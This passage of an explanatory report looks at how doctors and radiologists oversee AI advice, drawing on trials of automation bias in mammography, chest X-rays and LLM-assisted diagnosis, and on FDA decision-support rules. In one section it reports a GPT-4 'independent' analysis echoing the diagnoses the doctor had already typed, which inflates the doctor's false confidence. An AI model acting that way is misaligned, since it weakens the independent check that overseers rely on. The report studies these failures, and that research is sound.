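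Randomised trials have not yet shown whether routine use of AI affects doctors' detection rates when they work without it. Altal and colleagues combined five trials in trainees and other less experienced doctors and found that AI raised detection by 17% in relative terms, but none of the trials tested the doctors afterwards without AI.

### Separating skill from effort

*Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter, describes the ACCEPT trial as still under way, but that trial will not by itself settle whether routine use of AI causes deskilling. It assigns patients to colonoscopy with or without AI, so the same doctors work both ways. A trial of deskilling has to assign doctors or whole centres, with some starting AI later than others. Detection rates among those yet to start would show whether detection was changing regardless of AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for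 randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it.

Such a trial would need to measure more than the detection rate. A second doctor could repeat some colonoscopies immediately to count the polyps the first had missed, which would largely remove the problem of comparing different patients. The endoscopists could also look for polyps in recorded videos, as a test they knew about. People usually try hard in a test, so the results would show how well they can detect polyps rather than how well they normally do in routine work.

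| Measurement in doctors who use AI | If only the patients changed | If effort fell | If skill was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adenomas missed in routine work without AI | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| Score in a video test without AI | Unchanged | Roughly unchanged | Falls |
| Unaided detection after the AI is removed for good | No recovery expected | Probably recovers quickly | Recovers slowly, with practice |

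Inspection times and eye tracking would also show whether doctors were hurrying or searching less of the image. Effort can change within a day. In a Montreal study, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, detection with AI was 49.9% in a doctor's first three colonoscopies of the day and 39.9% in later ones, while detection without AI stayed at about 40%. Doctors don't lose a skill within a day, so tiredness or growing indifference to the alerts is a more likely cause. If the fall in detection in Poland has a similar cause, changing how doctors work with AI may help more than retraining them.

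## Mammography: how the order of human and machine reading changes errors

During a colonoscopy, the AI's boxes appear while the doctor is still searching. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is a still image, so a screening programme can choose whether radiologists see the AI's result before or after they judge the image. It can also choose who makes the final decision when the radiologists and the AI disagree.

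Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have mammograms. In Sweden, women are invited every one and a half to two years from the age of 40. Radiologists find cancer in roughly five to seven of every 1,000 women screened. If a mammogram looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram and a consensus meeting settles the difficult cases. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The gain is small for twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Two readers also miss visible signs of cancer,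 as 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

### An earlier generation of software

US clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) in the 2000s. The software marked suspicious spots on the mammogram, and radiologists were supposed to read the image first and then check the marks. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues found that CAD did not make screening more accurate. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, but chance could explain the difference. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Lång and colleagues add that CAD increased false alarms and costs. Another large US study, by Lehman and colleagues in 2015, also found no gain in accuracy.

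Having the radiologist judge first is therefore not enough to make an inaccurate aid useful. Newer systems are much more accurate, so their advice is more useful, but radiologists also have more reason to follow it when it is wrong.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram they saw a rating from a simulated system that they believed was a real AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave them reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

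The radiologists' experience with mammograms varied widely, as Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports.

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
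| Very experienced | 5 | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column corresponds to d in the override formula, the chance that a person corrects a machine error. The radiologists also gave a wrong rating in nearly a fifth of the cases where the advice was right, which corresponds to f. If these rates applied to all 40 mammograms in the second set, the inexperienced group would have been wrong in 38% of cases, the moderately experienced group in 36% and the very experienced group in 29%. Anyone who copied the fake AI would have been wrong in 30%, so only the very experienced group would have done better, and only slightly.

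Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to accept a rating that was too high, which in practice could lead to needless tests. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with brain scans, found a similar pattern. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

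Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists on the same mammograms without advice. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without wrong advice, so the gap between the last two columns cannot be attributed to wrong advice alone. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests several safeguards, including showing users the AI's confidence level and teaching them how it reaches its results.

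### Planted errors and real ones

An AI in clinical use should be wrong much less often than the 12 times in 40 in the Dratsch study, and the review *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying that study's percentages directly to practice. Rarer errors do less harm in total, but complacency may make each one harder to catch.

Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in most experiments. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is less common. Experiments may therefore make readers more alert than they are at work. But experiments may also exaggerate the consequences of errors, because a BI-RADS rating can be wrong without changing what happens to the patient.

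AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study that used a commercial AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Every reader worked without AI first, but familiarity with the images would more likely have raised sensitivity than lowered it.

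The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. The AI showed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have found suspicious. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

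The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This 6% change seems too small to explain such a large fall, although AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* treats the eye-tracking data as an explanation for the missed cancers. The readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

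AuntMinnieEurope contrasts the experiment with another from the same month, in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. The two results are compatible because an AI that is usually right can improve radiologists' average performance while making their performance worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. Researchers have to study AI in working screening programmes to find out whether patients benefit overall.

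### MASAI: AI decides how many people read the scan

Sweden's MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a procedure that used an AI called Transpara:

1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with a score of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.
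3. The radiologist knows the score from the start but first reads the images without any marks. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists have instructions to recall the woman unless the AI's finding is obviously false.

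Lång and colleagues chose to show the score first because they wanted it to influence the radiologists. They expected a high score to help radiologists miss fewer cancers and a low score to help them raise fewer false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 with a score of 10, but in only about one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7.

Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Radiologists recalled 2.1% of women in the AI group and 1.9% in the comparison group, a difference that chance could explain. The AI group had only seven more false alarms and required 44% fewer readings.

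Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers narrowly ruled out the 20% increase they had set out to exclude, but the trial was too small to show whether AI reduces interval cancers.

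These rates amount to about 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group, although radiologists had found 76 more cancers at screening. Many of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Doctors would have caught some at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase, so needless diagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

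The radiologists were willing to override the AI. They were instructed to recall nearly all women in the highest-risk 1%, but recalled only 38.9% of them. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 recalled from this group had cancer. Dismissing the other warnings kept false alarms down, but these figures do not show how many of those warnings were correct.

All the readings took place at one hospital unit, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The trial therefore provides little evidence about inexperienced readers, who followed wrong advice most often in the Dratsch experiment. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much if studies keep showing that it is safe.

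### PRAIM: AI challenges a radiologist's all-clear

Germany's PRAIM study, by contrast, kept two human readers for every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 sites that used an AI from the German company Vara. Screening worked like this:

1. The AI tags more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also selects about 1.5% as highly suspicious but does not show this at first.
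2. Two radiologists read each examination independently. Each can use either the AI software or an ordinary viewer.
3. If a radiologist using the AI calls a highly suspicious examination normal, the "safety net" opens an alert that shows the suspicious area. The radiologist can then change the decision or keep it.
4. If either radiologist still considers the examination suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

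The safety net alerted radiologists in 2,233 examinations, and they changed their decision in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist reading the same examination may have spotted some of these cancers independently, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they say all 204 would otherwise have been missed.

Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. Those 20 would not have been recalled if the radiologists had followed the AI. Recalls after a radiologist accepted an alert were far more likely to find cancer (38%) than recalls despite a "normal" tag (1%).

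After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Without the adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to make this adjustment because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing their software, and some used the AI viewer for the tagged examinations and an ordinary one for the rest. The researchers' checks gave consistent results, but the MASAI trial is stronger evidence because it assigned women at random.

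More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ cancers of the milk ducts, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the detection rate suggests. The 2025 results do not include interval cancers, which the researchers planned to examine after two to three years.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist sees before reading | Risk score | "Normal" tag on more than half of examinations |
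| What the radiologist sees afterwards | Marks, if the score is 8 or higher | An alert, after calling a highly suspicious examination normal |
| Number of human readers | One for scores 1 to 9, two for score 10 | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 21 and 19 | 37 and 38 |
| Change in number of readings | 44% fewer | None |
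| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not included in the 2025 results |

### Judging before or after the AI

In both programmes, radiologists see a reassuring AI result before they read the images. The Nottingham experiment suggests that this is risky, because readers missed more cancers when the AI had found nothing. It may do little harm in practice if the AI rarely misses a cancer that a radiologist would have found. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", which seems to support this, but the tag may have made them less careful and so lowered the count. MASAI's interval cancer rate is better evidence, because it includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and it did not rise.

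In PRAIM, the software shows its alert only after the radiologist has made an independent judgment, which avoids prompting false alarms in scans that the radiologist would have cleared correctly. This order also leaves a record of the first decision, so the programme can count how often an alert changed it and check what the further tests found. In MASAI, the radiologist knows the score from the start, so nobody can tell what the decision would have been without it.

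Radiologists who judge a mammogram before seeing the AI's result can still be swayed by bad advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) describes radiology residents who rated mammograms, saw the AI's result and could then revise their ratings. Some revised them because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they could become surer of a rating without having found anything new in the image.

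*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a French experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw a first reader's marks, which came at random from either an AI or one of five other radiologists. In half of the cases, they knew the source.

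Second readers' final decisions were correct in 80.8% of readings when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a person had. The difference arose because the AI raised more false alarms. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. They also corrected more of the AI's errors when they knew that an AI had made the marks.

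These radiologists were more sceptical of AI than those in the Dratsch experiment, perhaps because they had first read a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes, whereas Dratsch's participants had just seen ten correct ratings in a row. Even so, their scepticism worked better against false alarms than against missed cancers. Across AI and human first readers, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. A missed cancer is harder to correct because the second reader has no mark to check and must search the whole image again.

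### Letting AI replace a reader

In MASAI and PRAIM, the AI could influence a radiologist but could not clear or recall anyone by itself. Other designs give AI more authority. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which AuntMinnie reported in 2023, an AI with one radiologist performed as well as two radiologists, and so did the AI alone.

England began a much larger test of this approach in November 2026. The £10 million trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It tests whether AI can replace the second human reader at 30 screening sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). If the radiologist and the AI read each mammogram independently, the radiologist has no AI result to defer to, and disagreements between them show which cases need another look. The benefit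 then depends on whoever settles the disagreements, who could still give the AI's opinion too much or too little weight.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores no longer matched the thresholds they had set on the older data, and they had to recalibrate it. An AI that works well in one set of clinics can be too strict or too lenient in another, and if a programme has fewer human readers, there are fewer people to notice.

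AI can also prompt further testing after radiologists have read a mammogram as normal. In ScreenTrustMRI, an AI identified women at high risk among those with normal mammograms, and some of them then had an MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the women who had the MRI were more than five times less likely to experience an "early detection failure". In this design, disagreement between the AI and the radiologist leads to a better test, so the radiologist does not have to agree that the mammogram is suspicious.

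Allowing AI to clear examinations without a radiologist would save the most work. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the examinations that the AI tagged "normal". Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15% compared with standard screening, while cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite a "normal" tag would have gone undetected at that screening.

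The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well. They might do better with fewer scans and a higher share of cancers, but Wolfe estimates that removing half the scans would raise that share only from about 0.4% to 0.8%, so cancer would still be rare. Radiologists might also lose practice at recognising normal variation, a form of deskilling. Unless they kept checking a random sample of the scans the AI cleared, a programme would learn of cancers the AI missed mainly when they appeared months or years later.

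## Whether explanations and AI training help doctors reject wrong advice

Radiologists who follow wrong advice often don't know how the AI arrived at it. After their mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues suggested teaching users how the system reaches its results. Like many regulators and developers, they hoped that professionals who see why a system recommends something can tell good advice from bad.

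Understanding an AI can mean several things. It can mean having an explanation of one output, such as a coloured patch showing which part of an X-ray influenced the result. It can also mean knowing where a particular system fails, as a pilot might know that the flight director's bars can return after a speed failure with a target nobody chose. Or it can come from general AI training, which covers how such systems work and the fact that they make mistakes, but not the weaknesses of one product. A doctor can have any one of these without the others, and researchers have tested explanations and general training far more than knowledge of specific failures.

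### What highlighted images reveal

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's estimates. For three of the six, the estimates came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw an image that highlighted the areas of the X-ray behind each estimate.

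Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | AI estimate only | AI estimate and highlighted image |
|---|---|---|
| Sound AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points. Highlighted images explaining its advice recovered about two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even at the top of that range, clinicians with the explanations would have done worse than clinicians with no AI.

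An image model calculates a probability from the brightness of many pixels. The highlighting is an estimate of which pixels affected that probability most, so the doctor sees a location but has to guess the reason. A highlighted patch over the lower lung would look much the same whether the model had responded to an infection, fluid or some irrelevant feature. If the model is responding to the sharpness of the whole image, there is no single place to highlight.

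In this experiment, however, the explanations sometimes showed the AI's bad reason. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes highlights on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician could have seen from these that the AI was responding to age instead of disease. Rejecting the advice requires noticing that the highlight is in the wrong place, concluding that the estimate is worthless, and making the diagnosis without it. Clinicians who are unsure of the diagnosis are the most likely to want the AI's help, and they may be the least able to make the diagnosis without it.

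Highlighting also adds little when the AI works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In a survey in the same review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. Such ratings are a poor guide to safety, because an explanation that makes doctors trust every result will do harm when the result is wrong.

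Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give explanations in words. Doctors can check a written explanation against the patient's notes, which they can't do with a coloured patch, but the explanation can be fluent and still wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

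### Doctors trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, found that general training did not prevent doctors from following a chatbot's mistakes. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received sound recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

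The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Each error probably had a larger effect than that, because the flawed-advice group received advice without errors in half of its cases. In addition, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

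Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so the 14 points measure the gap between wrong and right advice, and the harm compared with no advice could be smaller. The trial does show that doctors who have studied AI, and who choose when to consult it, can still miss its serious errors.

Training may still help doctors get more out of a model that is right. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the reasoning of American physicians who had no special training in using it. In a later trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians in Pakistan who had learned to use language models averaged 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without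 one.

That trial did not test whether AI education helps doctors, although its abstract concludes that they need it. Both groups had been trained, and the researchers randomised only access to the model. The gain was much larger than in the American trial, which could be because of the training or because the doctors started from such a low level that almost any good reference would have helped.

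In both trials the model alone did better than the doctors who could use it. In Pakistan its lead was 11.5 points. The doctors must have failed to ask for some correct answers or rejected them, which means a high f in the override formula. So a group of doctors can accept too much wrong advice and too little right advice, and training that only makes them more sceptical, or more trusting, would reduce one error but increase the other. Both trials used written cases in which somebody had already collected the relevant facts, so the model's lead does not carry over directly to a ward, where the doctor has to collect them before entering them.

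### Combining two judgments of the same image

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2023) reports an economics experiment on why good advice can fail to help. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients and gave a probability for each possible finding, sometimes with the AI's probability and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

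The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its figures, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Although the average was flat, radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range. They also did worse with AI in cases where, on their own, they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

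Someone who used the AI's figure correctly could never lose by it on average, since extra information can at worst be useless. To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises an estimate. Using odds (a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7), the model is

log(odds after) = w₁ × log(likelihood ratio) + w₂ × log(odds before)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives this result to patients with the condition than to patients without it. An ideal reasoner sets both weights to 1 and calculates the ratio among patients who already looked equally suspicious to the radiologist, to count only what the AI adds.

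In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave a weight of only 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own judgment. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence would compare it with the 10% base rate and get a likelihood ratio of almost 4. Giving that ratio full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 62%. A weight of 0.26 would raise it to only about 38%, so underweighting the AI limits the error from double-counting.

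The real radiologists made this kind of error. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them. Underweighting the AI's figure could not have produced this result by itself, because it would make the radiologists adjust their estimates too little, but still in the right direction.

Participants got these results despite being introduced to the AI. They had read how researchers developed it and how well it performed on different conditions, studied 50 examples of its output, and passed a comprehension test. Only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. They knew roughly how good the AI was, but not how much its estimate should add to their own in a given case.

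Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless doctors can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This conclusion is sound for the task they studied, which involved two main findings on chest X-rays and an AI that displayed only probabilities. It is less secure as a general rule, because the radiologists varied widely and 48% of them improved with the AI. Some forms of advice also require less arithmetic from the radiologist, such as PRAIM's safety-net alerts in mammography.

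### Trials of remedies

A warning might alert doctors to AI errors they can't easily spot themselves. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based the light on the average rating from three language models of different families.

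Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest success among the remedies, though its size is uncertain and the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light cannot be separated in this trial. The improvement also depended little on the doctors' understanding, because a doctor who distrusted every red recommendation would have benefited without knowing what was wrong with it.

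The planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted mistakes into one model's advice, and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake without any planting, and the light would then be green. Hospitals would need to test the method on real ChatGPT errors.

Another remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared this order with its reverse among 70 US doctors, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently. After the doctor and the model had both analysed the case, the model set out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis.

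| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was small enough to be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, as one would expect with an AI that is usually right. The trial contained no planted errors, so it provides little evidence on whether judging first protects doctors against wrong advice, which is the main reason for doing it.

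The doctor-first order had a problem. In 48% of a sample of those cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was apparently influenced by what the doctor had typed. A doctor who sees the AI agree will then feel more confident, even though its opinion is partly his own. A better design would withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until it had finished its own analysis.

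When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's advice, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps still improved more often than they worsened, rising in 52 cases and falling in 12. Some of the improvement may have come just from looking at the case again, because there was no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without AI.

Stating the AI's uncertainty might also help doctors decide when to check. The benchmark figure and the score in the 2026 Qazi trial are versions of this. But doctors also need to know how to use such numbers. The radiologists in the Agarwal experiment had exact probabilities, and the uncertain ones misled them most. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the system's accuracy.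 The system's developers now plan to display its certainty beside each suggestion.

### Learning from errors

Showing doctors how their patients fare seems the most natural way to help them eventually discover that an AI is misleading them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this under conditions that should have made the discovery easy. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

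The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50.

The physicians' own choices had hidden the evidence, because on average they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. They left about 13 of the other patients untreated, and for that group they judged the drug's effect almost exactly right. Their rating for the first group is close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, as if they had credited the drug with every recovery. In a second experiment the drug had no effect,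 and the physicians failed to realise it.

The physicians had only the labels and the outcomes to go on, whereas a doctor in practice would know something about the disease. But feedback in practice is also slower and less complete. An AI's label affects what the doctor does, and therefore which of the AI's errors the doctor can see. Hospitals could address this problem by sometimes checking cases in which everyone agreed with the AI, or by giving doctors practice cases with known answers.

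Doctors change how often they override an AI as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first they rejected 30% of its positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The fall could mean that they had learned the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is too blunt a measure to distinguish between these explanations. Telling them apart would require a count of the AI's errors that radiologists accepted in each year.

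Training doctors on a system's known failures remains the least tested idea. None of the trials above compared doctors who had learned one system's typical mistakes with doctors who had not. The closest evidence comes from the French mammography experiment, in which radiologists had read a summary of the system's typical mistakes and still missed many cancers. Medical schools are starting to teach AI's limits. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that combines a lecture on those limits with diagnosis using a chatbot.

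### The independent-review test in US law

US law relies on doctors' ability to check an AI's reasoning when it decides which software needs regulating. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI systems. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the Act, exempt software has to meet four criteria:

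1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The first criterion keeps AI for colonoscopy, mammography and chest X-rays under regulation, no matter how well its advice is explained. The independent-review test therefore matters most for software that works from text and test results, such as a program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and laboratory values.

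For software to pass the test, the FDA recommends that developers state in plain language whom it is for, what information it uses, how they built and validated it, and what is known or missing about the individual patient. Software for urgent decisions fails because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The guidance warns that time pressure makes automation bias worse. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 version added time pressure and the level of automation to the test.

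One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still fails the FDA's test because it does not show which details it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The test is reasonable for software that applies a published rule. If a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches a guideline, the doctor can check the match against the guideline. A model that has learned its own patterns from data is harder to check. Its validation results can help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but a doctor can't tell from them whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

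There is little evidence that doctors who can review a recommendation will do so effectively. Physicians in the 2025 Qazi trial had the full case and still followed planted errors. Those in the drug experiment saw the outcome of every decision. Disclosure may not even change how doctors regard a tool. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a 2026 experiment with written cases, additional information had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their decisions or on how effective they thought the AI was.

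The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it says only that developers "may need" to run usability tests in some cases. A useful test would have doctors similar to the intended users review cases in which the software was sometimes wrong. The developer would then count how many wrong and how many correct recommendations the doctors rejected. The test should use errors the software really makes and show them in the setting where doctors would encounter them, a realism that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS lacked.

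## Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a way to stop

The doctors in those trials could consider a recommendation before anyone acted on it, but the supervisors of a trading system see its orders only after it has sent them. On 1 August 2012 an order router at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders in the first 45 minutes of the trading day. The firm lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw large positions building up from the opening, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router, and one of their attempts to fix it spread the fault.

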